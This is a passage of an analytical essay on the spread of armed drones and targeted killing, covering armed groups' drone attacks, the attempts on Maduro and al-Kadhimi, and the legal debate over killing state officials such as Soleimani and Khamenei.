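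Morocco is a borderline case. In June 2026 one of its drones killed three militants, including Lahbib Mohamed Abdelaziz, a military commander of the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara. Unconfirmed reports describe a similar killing in April 2021, five months before Morocco received its first TB2s. Whether these killings count as operations abroad depends partly on the status of Western Sahara, which Morocco claims and the United Nations still lists as a territory awaiting self-government.

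### Imitation or the same need

In *Droning On* (2017), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz studied why military drones spread between 1994 and 2011. They found that states facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek most kinds of drone. Democracies and autocracies were more likely than regimes that mix features of both to develop armed drones. Technical capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most advanced models.

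The first finding supports the explanation of parallel need, which is that governments with insurgents or hostile neighbours want drones whatever the Americans do. This explanation fits Turkey, Nigeria and Burkina Faso well. The finding about capacity is probably more outdated, because the data stop before Turkey began to export drones. A country no longer needs its own engineers if it can buy a working system and have its crews trained abroad.

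Drone Wars UK describes African governments that bomb insurgents as "aping the counterterror strategy of western states". The strategies are similar, but governments were bombing rebels from the air long before 2001. Goxho (2026), in a policy brief on remote warfare, calls the resemblance a "shared grammar of violence" that its Western originators never meant to create. Yet the advantages she lists, low cost and no dead soldiers to explain at home, would appeal to a government whether or not it was imitating the American programme.

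Owning armed drones does not seem to be enough to make a state practise targeted killing regularly, judging by Bode's 2023 list of states that do. Bode gives the number as seven but names eight, and all of them except Libya had armed drones before Turkish exports took off in 2021. Libya is an odd inclusion, since until recently it was mostly a place where other countries carried out strikes. The many governments that bought TB2s after 2021 had the equipment to begin the practice by 2023, but almost none of them are on the list. Some may have needed more time, and Morocco might belong on a newer version.

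The spread of armed drones is weak evidence that the norm has spread with them. Most buyers were either fighting wars of their own or not at war, and did not need another country's example. Imitation is easiest to see in how governments justify killing people abroad. Britain adopted the "unwilling or unable" argument, and Erdoğan cited what other countries were already doing.

Turkey may soon provide a better test of whether need alone explains its targeted killings. In May 2025 the PKK announced that it would disarm and dissolve. The AK Party's *We are determined to completely free our country from the 40-year vortex* (2025) reports that Erdoğan welcomed the decision but said Turkey would keep fighting those who persisted. If need alone explains the killings, they should end once the PKK has disarmed. If they continue against other enemies, Turkey will still be exercising the right Erdoğan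 claimed in 2019, even though the war for which he claimed it is over.

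## Armed groups and criminal organisations: adoption outside states

Buying a TB2 requires a government, a defence budget and a willing supplier. Most armed groups have none of these, yet some used armed drones before most states did. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) records 1,122 drone attacks by armed groups from 2006 to the end of 2023, more than 90% of them in the Middle East and North Africa.

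### The order of adoption

Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and finances, was the first armed group to attack with drones. In 2006 it launched three armed drones at Israel, and Israeli fighter jets shot down all three. The next such attack that Haugstvedt records came eight years later, when Hezbollah struck a rival group in Syria.

Islamic State increased the number of drone attacks by armed groups by using commercial drones. In October 2016 one of these drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy. In January 2017 the group released a video of nearly a dozen attacks from the air. Its campaign peaked that spring and then shrank as it lost territory. Haugstvedt attributes 257 attacks to the group, and almost all the attacks recorded in 2017 to its defence of Mosul and Raqqa.

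The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen and receive drones and training from Iran, have carried out 431 attacks, more than any other group. They are also unusual in attacking targets such as airports, oil facilities and merchant ships. By 2023, groups with ties to Iran accounted for more than half of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data.

Armed groups and cartels in other regions later adopted drones on a smaller scale. Haugstvedt could verify 22 attacks in Mexico, many of them involving the Jalisco New Generation cartel. Mexican officials report far more, but don't give the dates and places needed to check them. In the Sahel, al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM used commercial drones first to scout and plan operations and later to attack.

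### Two counts for Colombia

Colombian groups began using drones in 2018 to watch over coca crops near the port of Tumaco, and the army reported the first armed drones there a year later, according to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS). Drone attacks rose sharply after a ceasefire broke down in March 2024. ACLED, which tracks political violence, recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry's figures for the same years are zero, 61 and 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

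The ministry and ACLED count different things. The ministry's figures cover only "effective" attacks, meaning those that hit something, and UNMAS notes that all 333 were against the security forces. According to Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'*, the ministry logged 8,395 drone attacks in 2025, so it judged about 4 per cent of them effective. ACLED relies mainly on press reports and local monitors, who may never hear of an attack that only a remote army patrol saw. It also records events, so several drones in one clash may count once. Because ACLED includes attacks on civilians and rival groups, the gap is even wider for attacks on the security forces alone.

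The ministry's numbers are hard to reconcile. Other official totals for 2024 are 115 and 119, which aren't comparable with 8,395. The minister gave the Senate the figure of 333 while defending an emergency economic decree, when his ministry wanted about $1.7 billion for defences against drones. He therefore had a reason to stress the threat, though the figure could still be correct. On either count, attacks increased about fourfold or more in a year, and ACLED found them in 41 municipalities in 2025, up from 12.

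UNMAS thinks the groups mostly want to control routes for drug trafficking and illegal mining, and have little hope of defeating the army. Civilians live along those routes. In July 2025 a drone attack during a clash between two groups killed a child and injured 11 other people in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border.

### Caracas, August 2018

On 4 August 2018 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was addressing a military parade in Caracas when two small drones exploded. They injured seven members of the National Guard but were too far from Maduro to harm him. CNN called the attack the first known attempt to kill a head of state with a drone bought at retail.

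Maduro blamed far-right groups and Colombia's outgoing president, Juan Manuel Santos, and said that many of the planners and financiers lived in Florida. Fortune (2018) reported that a Colombian source called the accusation "baseless". John Bolton, the American national security adviser, denied any US role and suggested that Maduro's government might have staged the attack as a pretext. The opposition leader Juan Guaidó suspected the same.

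Seven months later, a man who said he was one of the organisers told CNN's Paton Walsh, Gallón and colleagues (2019, *Inside the August plot to kill Maduro with drones*) that defectors from the Venezuelan army had carried out the attack with others, and that Colombia was not involved. He also said he had met American officials three times after the attack, but CNN found no proof of this. He supplied videos of the preparations, and parts of his account matched the Venezuelan interior minister's. By the time he spoke, American officials briefed on the intelligence believed that the attack was genuine and had gone wrong. Army defectors are therefore the most likely culprits, but much of the evidence comes from one anonymous man, and no independent inquiry has tested it.

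The organiser justified the attempt as a last resort after peaceful methods had failed, and admitted that it could have killed bystanders. David Cameron had also argued that he had no other way to stop Reyaad Khan, but the organiser was making the much older case for killing a tyrant, which did not depend on an American precedent.

Governments disagreed about what had happened, but none defended killing a president. Cuba, Bolivia and Nicaragua condemned the attack, Spain denounced the violence, and the European Union asked for a thorough and transparent investigation.

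Venezuela responded with mass arrests, and activists say the authorities tortured some of the prisoners. By August 2022 courts had sentenced 17 people. One of them, the opposition lawmaker Juan Requesens, received eight years, although his family and Guaidó denied that he had taken part (Sequera, 2022, *Venezuela opposition leader sentenced to 8 years in prison*). That December three more defendants received 30 years each. A UN working group had called two of those arrests arbitrary, according to The Malaysian Insight's *3 get 30 years’ jail for drone attack on Venezuelan leader*.

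### Baghdad, November 2021

Iraq's Iran-backed parties did badly in the October 2021 election, and security forces killed and wounded some of their supporters who protested. On 5 November Qais al-Khazali, leader of the militia Asaib Ahl al-Haq, publicly threatened Prime Minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi with legal action. Early on 7 November two drones carrying explosives struck al-Kadhimi's home in Baghdad's fortified Green Zone. He was unhurt, but six guards were reportedly wounded, according to USIP's *Role of Iran Proxies in Kadhimi Attack*.

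Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack. Within two hours of the first reports, a spokesman for another militia, Kataib Hezbollah, wrote that no Iraqi would want to waste a drone on al-Kadhimi's house when there were "many less expensive ways" to attack it. Al-Khazali also hinted that someone had staged the attack to distract from the killing of protesters. The Washington Institute's *Muqawama Meltdown, Part 2* judged that the same operator was probably responsible for a series of similar incidents since July 2020, including one over a Kurdish leadership compound in Erbil.

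Two Iraqi security officials told Reuters that Kataib Hezbollah and Asaib Ahl al-Haq had carried out the drone attack on Iraq's prime minister together, but a militia source confirmed only Kataib Hezbollah's part (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran-Backed Militia Staged Drone Attack on Iraqi PM, Say Officials*). Iran's role is less clear. According to the Soufan Center's *Iraq Prime Minister Survives Election-Related Attack* (2021), Iran had probably approved the attempt, while an Iranian spokesman deplored it and called for the culprits to be found. Three weeks after the attack, the official inquiry had not named anyone. By then the authorities had arrested some of the investigating officers for failing to collect fingerprints, Rudaw reported.

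So Kataib Hezbollah was probably involved, but the evidence that has reached the public comes from anonymous officials and outside analysts.

Foreign governments reacted quickly. President Biden denounced the attack and offered help with the investigation. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Press Statement on 7 November Assassination Attempt* condemned it "in the strongest terms" and treated it as terrorism. Even Hadi al-Ameri, who led another Iran-backed faction, condemned it. Many governments had said nothing about the Western strikes in Syria six years earlier, but this time the target headed a recognised government, and they could object to the attackers without losing an ally. The militias' denials suggest that they did not think they could defend such a killing, even to Iraqis who disliked al-Kadhimi.

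### How many attacks were targeted killings

Under the definitions used so far, only a state can carry out a targeted killing. Very few of these attacks would qualify even if a state had made them.

Haugstvedt classified attacks by type of target and had no category for named individuals. About half were aimed at military targets. In another quarter the target was unknown, mostly because defenders had brought the drone down first. Haugstvedt concludes that armed groups choose their targets with discrimination, meaning that they prefer barracks to crowds, but a drone sent against a barracks will usually kill whoever is there.

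The clearest exception comes from Afghanistan, where a Taliban drone killed Piram Qul in May 2021, according to Afghanistan International. Qul, a former member of parliament, was leading local resistance in the north. New Lines Magazine's *The drone unit that helped the Taliban win the war* reports that the unit saw his death as a way to break the morale of the northern security forces. The Taliban had already used a drone against the governor of Kunduz, wounding eight of his bodyguards.

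A Houthi strike on a military parade in January 2019 is harder to classify. It fatally wounded a senior intelligence officer, Saleh Tamah (The New Arab's *Top Yemen brass dies after Houthi drone strike on loyalist airbase* (2019)). DW reported that Houthi media described the target as "the leadership of the invaders", which may mean particular generals or whichever senior officers attended.

The attempts on Maduro and al-Kadhimi bring the count to five cases up to 2023. Even if the true number were fifty, it would be less than 5 per cent of Haugstvedt's total. Revenge for a leader's death does not always target another leader. In March 2026, after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, an Iraqi militia claimed a drone attack on American troops at Baghdad's airport (Arab News, *Iraqi militia claims drone attack targeting US troops in Baghdad*, 2026).

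One likely reason is that finding a particular person takes informers and patient surveillance. Most armed groups have only small aircraft that cannot stay up for long. A gunman may serve them better for a planned assassination.

### Did states teach them?

The best evidence that armed groups learned from the drones used against them comes from the Taliban, whose members had lived under American drones for years. One member of its drone unit praised the weapon's "very exact" targeting. MIT Technology Review's *After 20 years of drone strikes, it’s time to admit they’ve failed* (2021), an opinion piece, points out that American officials had promoted their drones in similar terms. Hezbollah was also an early target. In 1992 Israel used a drone to guide the air strike that killed the group's leader, Abbas al-Musawi, and Hezbollah's own drone programme probably began later that decade.

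Pakistan looks like a third case. The Pakistani Taliban (TTP) carried out drone attacks without admitting them, then began to claim them openly in mid-2025. The change resembles the American government's earlier move from silence to open defence, but RSIS's *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones’ Diffusion into Pakistan’s Threat Landscape* gives a local explanation. The TTP had feared a public backlash, but started claiming its attacks because a rival coalition, IMP, was already claiming its own and getting the attention. IMP had learned its skills mainly from al-Qaeda.

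The simpler explanation is that drones became cheap. An American military drone cost about $7 million at the start of the century, while a small commercial one now sells for as little as $2,000 (Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025)). In Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf*, Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed found that military-grade drones had reached only three armed groups, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all with Iranian backing. They found a much wider spread only when they included commercial models.

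The timing also suggests that the American example was not enough to make armed groups adopt drones. By October 2016 the United States had been killing people with drones outside conventional battlefields for almost 14 years, and hardly any armed group had managed to do anything similar. Once suitable aircraft were on sale to anyone, dozens of attacks followed within months. If the example had been enough, there should have been earlier adoption, or at least more failed attempts.

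The war in Ukraine helps to explain how armed groups in Colombia use drones, though not how Islamic State used them in 2017. Latin America Reports' *Drone attacks increasingly affect civilians in Colombia’s conflict* traces the Colombian groups' tactics to the wars in Ukraine and Sudan. UNMAS cites reports that members of Colombian and Mexican criminal organisations joined Ukraine's foreign legion to get drone training. It also points to former guerrillas who took their knowledge of explosives to new groups after the 2016 peace agreement. These groups did learn from states, but they learned how to fight with drones on a battlefield. Iran taught its allies more directly, by supplying them with drones.

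There is even less evidence that armed groups borrowed states' justifications. Erdoğan cited other countries because he wanted their governments to accept his claim. An armed group that already regards its war as just has little to gain from quoting Article 51. The Houthis, for example, spoke only of invaders. Governments have also learned from armed groups. Russian and Ukrainian forces adopted techniques that Islamic State had made familiar, and in Haiti the interim prime minister's office organised armed drone attacks on gangs.

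### What a treaty can reach

Armed groups cannot join the treaties that bind states. Humanitarian law still binds organised groups that are parties to an armed conflict, whether or not they have agreed to it, so a rebel commander who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime. A cartel that is not a party to any armed conflict is subject only to ordinary criminal law. Some groups have made voluntary pledges, for example to give up landmines, but nobody can force the others to do the same.

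A new weapons treaty would therefore affect these groups through its member states, which could promise not to supply the weapon to anyone and to punish people who make, keep or use it on their territory. The 1997 mine treaty includes both kinds of obligation. Enforcement would depend on customs officers, police and courts.

Supply controls are most likely to work when the supplier is a government, because other governments can pressure or sanction it. Even then they can fail. The Security Council banned arms deliveries to the Houthis in 2015, but the Houthis were still attacking ships with drones in 2023. Small commercial drones are even harder to control, because farmers, surveyors and film crews buy the same models.

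Colombia shows how much controlling armed groups' drones depends on domestic law. In July 2025 its government proposed a bill to register drone users, regulate imports and sales, and make it a crime to equip a drone with explosives. The Senate was still considering it in October, although ministers had asked for urgency. The number of registered drones rose from 55 in 2022 to 7,291 in 2025. Registration may help the police trace lawful owners, but groups that already smuggle cocaine can presumably smuggle drones into the country too.

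A criminal prosecution also needs a suspect and usable evidence. Three weeks after the attack on al-Kadhimi, Iraq's investigators had neither. Venezuela obtained convictions, but many people outside its government do not trust them. Attribution is getting harder as more forces fly drones in the same places. Just Security notes that, two decades ago, investigators could confidently trace a drone strike in Somalia to the United States. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the Somali army, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State now all use drones there.

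A ban on autonomous weapons could limit what armed groups obtain from governments, but it would do much less if ordinary commercial drones gained the same capabilities.

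## From Soleimani to Khamenei: the killing of state officials

The governments that condemned the drone attacks on Nicolás Maduro and Mustafa al-Kadhimi were upholding an old rule. The political scientist Ward Thomas traces the norm against assassinating foreign leaders to the seventeenth century and explains it by both interests and ideas. Powers with large armies gained from keeping conflict on the battlefield, because a poisoner with few resources could cancel their advantage. Europeans had also begun to think of war as a contest between states, in which an enemy ruler acted for his country rather than for himself.

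Governments still plotted assassinations despite the norm. During the Cold War the United States made repeated secret attempts to kill Fidel Castro. When it later attacked foreign rulers openly, officials denied trying to kill them. After American aircraft bombed Muammar Gaddafi's compound in 1986, a member of Congress asked how an attack on his living quarters could be anything but an assassination attempt. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger answered that "living quarters" was a "loose term". According to Just Security's *Khamenei’s Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban*, the administration had prepared a statement that would have presented Gaddafi's death as a stroke of luck.

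In 1990 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, dismissed the head of the air force for admitting that the United States planned to target Saddam Hussein. Cheney said officials never talked about "the targeting of specific individuals who are officials of other governments". A few months later the United States bombed Iraq's leadership sites anyway. Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser, eventually conceded that "we targeted all the places where Saddam might have been".

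These denials were hypocritical, but they showed that American officials still thought they could not defend killing a foreign ruler. Officials stayed cautious about this long after they began defending the killing of terrorists.

### Why officials might stay protected

*Membership has its Privileges* (Keating, 2022) offered a reason why the two categories might stay separate. Keating thought other scholars were probably too worried about a "norm cascade", in which the American example would make targeted killing an ordinary part of relations between all states. He used a distinction from the English School of international relations. An international system includes every actor that others have to reckon with, including armed groups. An international society includes only states that recognise one another as members and accept common rules. On this account, states tolerated the killing of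 al-Qaeda's leaders because al-Qaeda was outside the society. Member states had no reason to accept the same treatment for themselves, so the society acted as a "firewall".

Mathias Großklaus, writing five years earlier, was less inclined to see one clear boundary. He connects the norm against assassination to both state sovereignty and liberal thought, and argues that governments can invoke either to reinterpret it. Sovereignty protects a ruler because he represents his country, whereas the liberal principle that nobody should die without a trial protects a suspected bomber as much as a ruler.

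The two sets of ideas conflict when the ruler is a tyrant, since concern for his victims can be an argument for killing him. The Church Committee faced this problem when it proposed its law against assassination, and admitted that Hitler and Stalin raised a question that "may be unanswerable". If Großklaus is right, the norm should be weakest for leaders who oppress their own people.

### Soleimani, January 2020

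On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport. He commanded the Quds Force, the part of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad and arms groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis. He was a serving general of a recognised state, and Iraq had not agreed to the attack.

The Trump administration first claimed that killing Soleimani was self-defence against an imminent attack, but soon argued instead that he had "American blood on his hands". Groups he supported had killed Americans, but that was a case for reprisal rather than self-defence. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a legal defence of a later war, returns to self-defence. It cites a rocket attack that killed an American contractor in December 2019, an attack on the embassy in Baghdad, and senior officials' conclusion that the Revolutionary Guards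 were planning more attacks, but gives no indication of how soon. This is close to the loose standard of imminence that the Justice Department had applied to Anwar al-Awlaki.

*Killing Khamenei* (Usher, 2026) recounts that Agnès Callamard, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, found that the United States had not supplied enough evidence of an imminent threat. Callamard also doubted that the law of war was the right "fit" for a single strike of this kind. The law of war normally lets a soldier attack an enemy general at any time. If it applies from the first shot between two countries, any government could kill a rival's general in peacetime and justify the killing on the grounds that generals are lawful targets. To prevent this, some lawyers argue that the law of war begins only with the second shot, so that human rights law governs the first. Most lawyers reject this theory,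 but Soleimani's killing illustrates the problem it is meant to solve.

France, Germany and Britain issued a joint statement about regional stability that did not mention Soleimani's killing. Their silence is a problem for Keating, who wrote two years later that such operations had so far been limited to violent non-state actors. His theory may still fit the case, because the United States had listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation in 2019, in effect removing Soleimani from the protected category before killing him. But it did this on its own authority, and Iran remained a member of the United Nations.

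### Al-Zawahiri, Haniyeh, Nasrallah and the scientists

A CIA drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor as leader of al-Qaeda, in Kabul in 2022. He held no state office. President Biden announced that "justice has been delivered", but according to Duroy and Trenta's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), his administration did not explain how the strike complied with international law. They take this as a sign that legal justification was disappearing. It may equally show that officials considered the legal argument settled, since the United States had claimed to be at war with al-Qaeda for more than twenty years.

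Israel carried out the next three killings, none of them by a conventional drone strike. Ismail Haniyeh, the head of Hamas's political bureau, died in a Tehran guesthouse in July 2024 while visiting for the inauguration of Iran's president. The Revolutionary Guards blamed a short-range projectile, while American newspapers reported that agents had hidden a bomb in the building. Israel did not admit responsibility until December. Its 2015 position on membership did not cover a purely political leader, so Israel would have had to show that Haniyeh had a part in the fighting.

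Hassan Nasrallah was an easier legal case. He led Hezbollah, which had been exchanging fire with Israel for almost a year when Israeli jets bombed his underground headquarters in Beirut in September 2024. Few lawyers doubted that the commander of an armed group in an active war was a lawful target. The harder question was whether the expected deaths in the apartment buildings above him were excessive. Duroy and Trenta nevertheless list both men's deaths among recent killings that governments openly acknowledged and gave only minimal legal justification for.

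Iran's nuclear scientists worked for a state but mostly did not command anyone. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the head of a secret weapons programme, was killed outside Tehran in November 2020, by most accounts with a remote-controlled machine gun. Israel did not admit that killing, but in June 2025 it killed a number of scientists in air strikes during an announced military campaign. In its *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025), Israel told the Security Council that Iran had publicly threatened to eliminate it and was rapidly developing nuclear and missile capabilities.

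If that claim is correct, it may help to justify attacking a nuclear plant, but it does not make a physicist a fighter. A scientist with no military rank is a civilian, and under the ICRC's test he loses protection only through an act that directly causes harm. Research on a bomb that does not yet exist is several steps away from harming anyone. Defenders of such killings answer that a country can rebuild its centrifuges more easily than it can replace its best physicists. That is a good military reason to kill them, but a civilian's legal protection depends on what he is doing, not on his value to the enemy.

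### The killing of Ali Khamenei

Israel had threatened Iran's supreme leader well before it killed him. On 19 June 2025 its defence minister, Israel Katz, said that one aim of that month's campaign was to prevent Khamenei's "existence", according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Unnamed American officials said that President Trump had vetoed an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei. But Trump had made threats of his own, and Iran protested in a letter circulated by the United Nations that these breached the inviolability of heads of state.

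At about 9:40 on the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli missiles struck the leadership compound in Tehran, where Khamenei was due to meet senior officials. The CIA had tracked him for months, learned of the meeting and told Israel, according to a New York Times account summarised by Al-Monitor (2026). Again, the weapons were not drones. F-15 jets fired dozens of munitions from a distance, including Blue Sparrow missiles, which leave the atmosphere before falling on their targets, as To Vima reported from The Wall Street Journal. The opening strikes of the war also killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the chief of staff, the defence minister and members of Khamenei's family.

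Duroy and Trenta believe that neither the United States nor Israel had directly killed a sitting head of state before Khamenei. This time nobody pretended the killing was an accident. The Israeli army announced it had targeted Khamenei in a "precise, large-scale operation". Trump celebrated the death of one of the "most evil people in History" and boasted that Khamenei could not escape American tracking systems.

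The United States gave its legal explanation for the war ten days later, in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) to the Security Council. It invoked its own self-defence and the collective defence of Israel, and listed Iranian attacks and threats going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. The letter does not mention Khamenei or his death. Israel sent its own letter the same day. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that Israel argued Iran's nuclear and missile programmes would soon have reached a stage where Israel could no longer defend itself effectively. Australia had used much the same "last window of opportunity" reasoning in 2017, though about terrorists.

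A fuller American argument appeared on 21 April, when Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, published the department's defence of the war. He argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, and probably for longer. In his view, the February attack therefore resumed an existing war, and the United States did not have to show that an Iranian attack was imminent. Rubinstein too left out the killing of Khamenei. The department posted the statement on its website but, unusually, did not send it to the media, according to ThePrint.

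Rubinstein took part of this reasoning from the campaign against terrorism. He quoted Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, who argued in 2016 against reassessing imminence before each strike on an armed group, and added that the principle "applies equally" to a war against another state. He also cited Daniel Bethlehem's 2012 principles, whose title limits them to attacks by non-state actors.

Critics found the argument weak even on its own terms. Trump had declared in June 2025 that the war with Iran was officially over, and in October the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* notes that an armed conflict can legally begin with the capture of a single soldier. If any continuing conflict removed the need to justify new force, a state could invade after such a capture without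 further justification. The critique also notes that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025. Omani mediators had expected talks between Iran and the United States to resume the week after the strikes.

### Who objected and who did not

The objections to Khamenei's killing were much louder than those to Soleimani's. President Vladimir Putin of Russia called it "a cynical violation of all norms of human morality and international law". According to AP's *Calls for peace and flashes of anger after US and Israeli attacks* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Russian counterpart that the "blatant killing of the leader of a sovereign state" was unacceptable. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, stated the norm most clearly, citing an "age-old convention" against targeting heads of state or government. Turkey's president, Erdoğan, who in 2019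 had claimed a right to kill terrorists wherever they were, said he was saddened.

Western governments mostly talked about what kind of man Khamenei had been. A French government spokesperson held him responsible for thousands of civilian deaths and concluded that "one can only welcome his disappearance", according to The Algemeiner's *Global Leaders React to the Killing of Iran’s Khamenei* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz shared "the relief of many Iranians". He acknowledged that states were respecting international law less and less, but saw little point in lecturing allies about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Australia and Canada openly supported the American strikes. The French and German statements welcomed the result without claiming that a state has a right to kill foreign leaders, much as Ban Ki-moon had after bin Laden's death.

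Many other governments avoided commenting directly on the strikes but condemned Iran for retaliating against its neighbours. The Security Council did the same in Resolution 2817, which had 136 co-sponsors, according to *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The number of co-sponsors is poor evidence that 136 countries accepted the killing, because Iran's missiles had hit states that took no part in the attack, and a government could object to that whatever it thought about Khamenei. The United States would also have vetoed any resolution against itself. In 2021, the Council condemned the attempt on al-Kadhimi at once because no permanent member was protecting the suspects.

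### From law to character

Duroy and Trenta argue that the norm against assassination used to survive violations because states either hid them or defended them in legal terms. Both reactions implied that killing a foreign opponent needed an excuse. They believe that in the recent cases the question has moved from whether the killing was lawful to whether the target deserved it. They consider this dangerous because critics can rebut a legal argument, for example by showing that no attack was imminent, but a claim that someone was evil is much harder to rebut. Almost any government can make that claim about its enemies.

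Trump's announcement and the French statement both fit this description. But Duroy and Trenta published their article two days after Khamenei's death, before the governments involved had sent their letters to the Security Council. Those letters and Rubinstein's statement show that the United States and Israel still thought they needed a legal argument for the war. The two American documents justify a war with Iran but contain no argument about Khamenei himself, leaving readers to infer that killing him was simply part of the war.

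Moral language was also not new, since Obama's administration had presented bin Laden's death as justice as well as self-defence. Two of the men on Duroy and Trenta's list, al-Zawahiri and Nasrallah, led armed groups that their attackers already claimed to be fighting. For state officials, the evidence of a trend consists mainly of the killings of Soleimani and Khamenei. It is still striking, because over those six years the American government went from offering a poor legal argument for killing a particular official to offering none.

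### A commander in an armed conflict

The United States and Israel could have made a serious legal argument for killing Khamenei. Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt set it out in *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?*, published by Just Security. They consider the war plainly illegal, but humanitarian law applies equally to aggressor and victim. Under that law, political rank neither protects a leader nor makes him a lawful target. An enemy may attack him if he is a member of the armed forces or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities.

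Iran's constitution gave Khamenei supreme command of the armed forces. That position alone would not make him a lawful target, just as being commander-in-chief does not make Britain's king one. Schmitt would treat a leader as a combatant if he regularly directs campaigns and operations. Milanovic thinks such a leader remains a civilian unless he is formally in the military, but loses protection while he makes operational decisions. They conclude that Khamenei was probably a lawful target on either view. He had reportedly ordered an attack on American forces in 2020 and the deployment of the Quds Force to Syria.

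They find the timing more difficult, because a civilian leader cannot easily be taking part in hostilities that have not started. Israel could reply that its conflict with Iran had never stopped. They think the United States' war began only that morning, so they suggest a "novel" argument for it, that Khamenei would almost certainly have been directing the fighting within minutes. They concede that an enemy could use the same reasoning to justify a surprise attack on an American president.

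In Verfassungsblog's *Killing Khamenei* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari rejects Duroy and Trenta's premise that Khamenei died outside an armed conflict. He thinks American missiles almost certainly hit other targets before the Israelis struck the compound. The Wall Street Journal's sources suggested otherwise, saying that Khamenei had to die in the first shots, even before Israel disabled Iran's air defences. Sari's objection does not depend only on the order of the strikes, because he also argues that the law of war covers the first shot. In his view, the theory that it applies only from the second shot is meant for isolated killings. Khamenei, by contrast, died amid more than 1,500 air and missile attacks.

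Sari is probably right about the law, but the result is perverse. A government that kills a foreign general in a single drone strike will have trouble showing that the law of war applies. If it kills the head of state in the opening minutes of a huge and illegal attack, that law clearly applies and may well permit the killing. The objection to the killing then rests entirely on the illegality of the war, and no court is likely to try the leaders who started it.

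Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, disagrees that Khamenei was a lawful target. He argues that American doctrine allowed attacks on political leaders only if they were really military commanders, and that counting Khamenei as one because of his constitutional role would make every head of state a target. This does not refute Milanovic and Schmitt, who do not rely on the constitutional role alone. But many presidents approve military operations, so Usher's warning about other heads of state still applies. He also thinks that if the killing was an assassination, American help with intelligence and refuelling may have broken the US ban on assassination, which also forbids indirect participation.

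The lawful-target argument does not cover everything that followed. On 3 March Israel reportedly struck an office of the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who elect the supreme leader. An Israeli defence official said, "We wanted to prevent them from picking a new supreme leader." Milanovic and Schmitt cannot see how electing a leader counts as taking part in hostilities.

In mid-March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, who had been negotiating indirectly with Washington. Usher regards this as a breach of the rule protecting negotiators. The treaty provision he cites protects envoys who approach under a white flag, so it fits poorly with an official who exchanges messages through mediators. Larijani's death could still deter future negotiators. Usher also reports that Katz announced a standing authority for the army to kill any senior Iranian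 official without further approval from ministers. The United States had delegated such decisions in its campaign against al-Qaeda, but here the targets were senior officials of a UN member state.

### The firewall after Khamenei

If Keating was predicting that states would confine targeted killing to people outside the society of states, the prediction failed within four years. Soleimani was arguably an ambiguous case, but Khamenei, the supreme leader of a country with embassies and a seat at the United Nations, was not. Rubinstein also took a rule that Egan had stated for armed groups and applied it to a state, Iran.

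A defender of Keating could reply that the attackers had stopped treating Iran as a member. The United States called the Iranian government a "uniquely dangerous actor" in its letter, and Merz called it a "terrorist" regime. But if a state loses its membership whenever a stronger one decides to kill its leader, no killing could count against the theory, and membership would offer little protection to those who need it. Keating does seem right that governments care more about their own kind. Russia, China and Pakistan defended Khamenei's position in terms that nobody used for al-Zawahiri.

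Großklaus explains the pattern of reactions better. Governments that condemned the killing appealed to sovereignty, while those that welcomed it pointed to the people Khamenei had oppressed. Each side could claim to be defending part of what the norm had always protected. On this reading, the norm is weaker mainly for brutal rulers with few powerful allies, and a popular elected president would keep most of its protection.

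Iran's response so far does not respect that limit. In July 2026 the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, vowed revenge on "criminals" whose names were on a list. Hamshahri, a newspaper owned by Tehran's city government, then published pictures of 13 foreign leaders, according to The Week's *Who are the 13 world leaders in Iran's kill list?* (2026). They included Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, but also the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, who had said their countries took no part in the strikes. An Iranian government spokeswoman also said that month that officials had begun preparing a legal complaint over Khamenei's death, The Jerusalem Post reported.

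## US strikes on alleged drug boats since September 2025

On 25 July 2025 President Trump secretly authorised the armed forces to attack foreign criminal groups that his administration had designated terrorist organisations. Eleven days later Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order allowing lethal strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. It reportedly did not require the military to identify anyone on board first, according to federal judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026). The first strike came on 2 September in the Caribbean, and the campaign later spread to the eastern Pacific.

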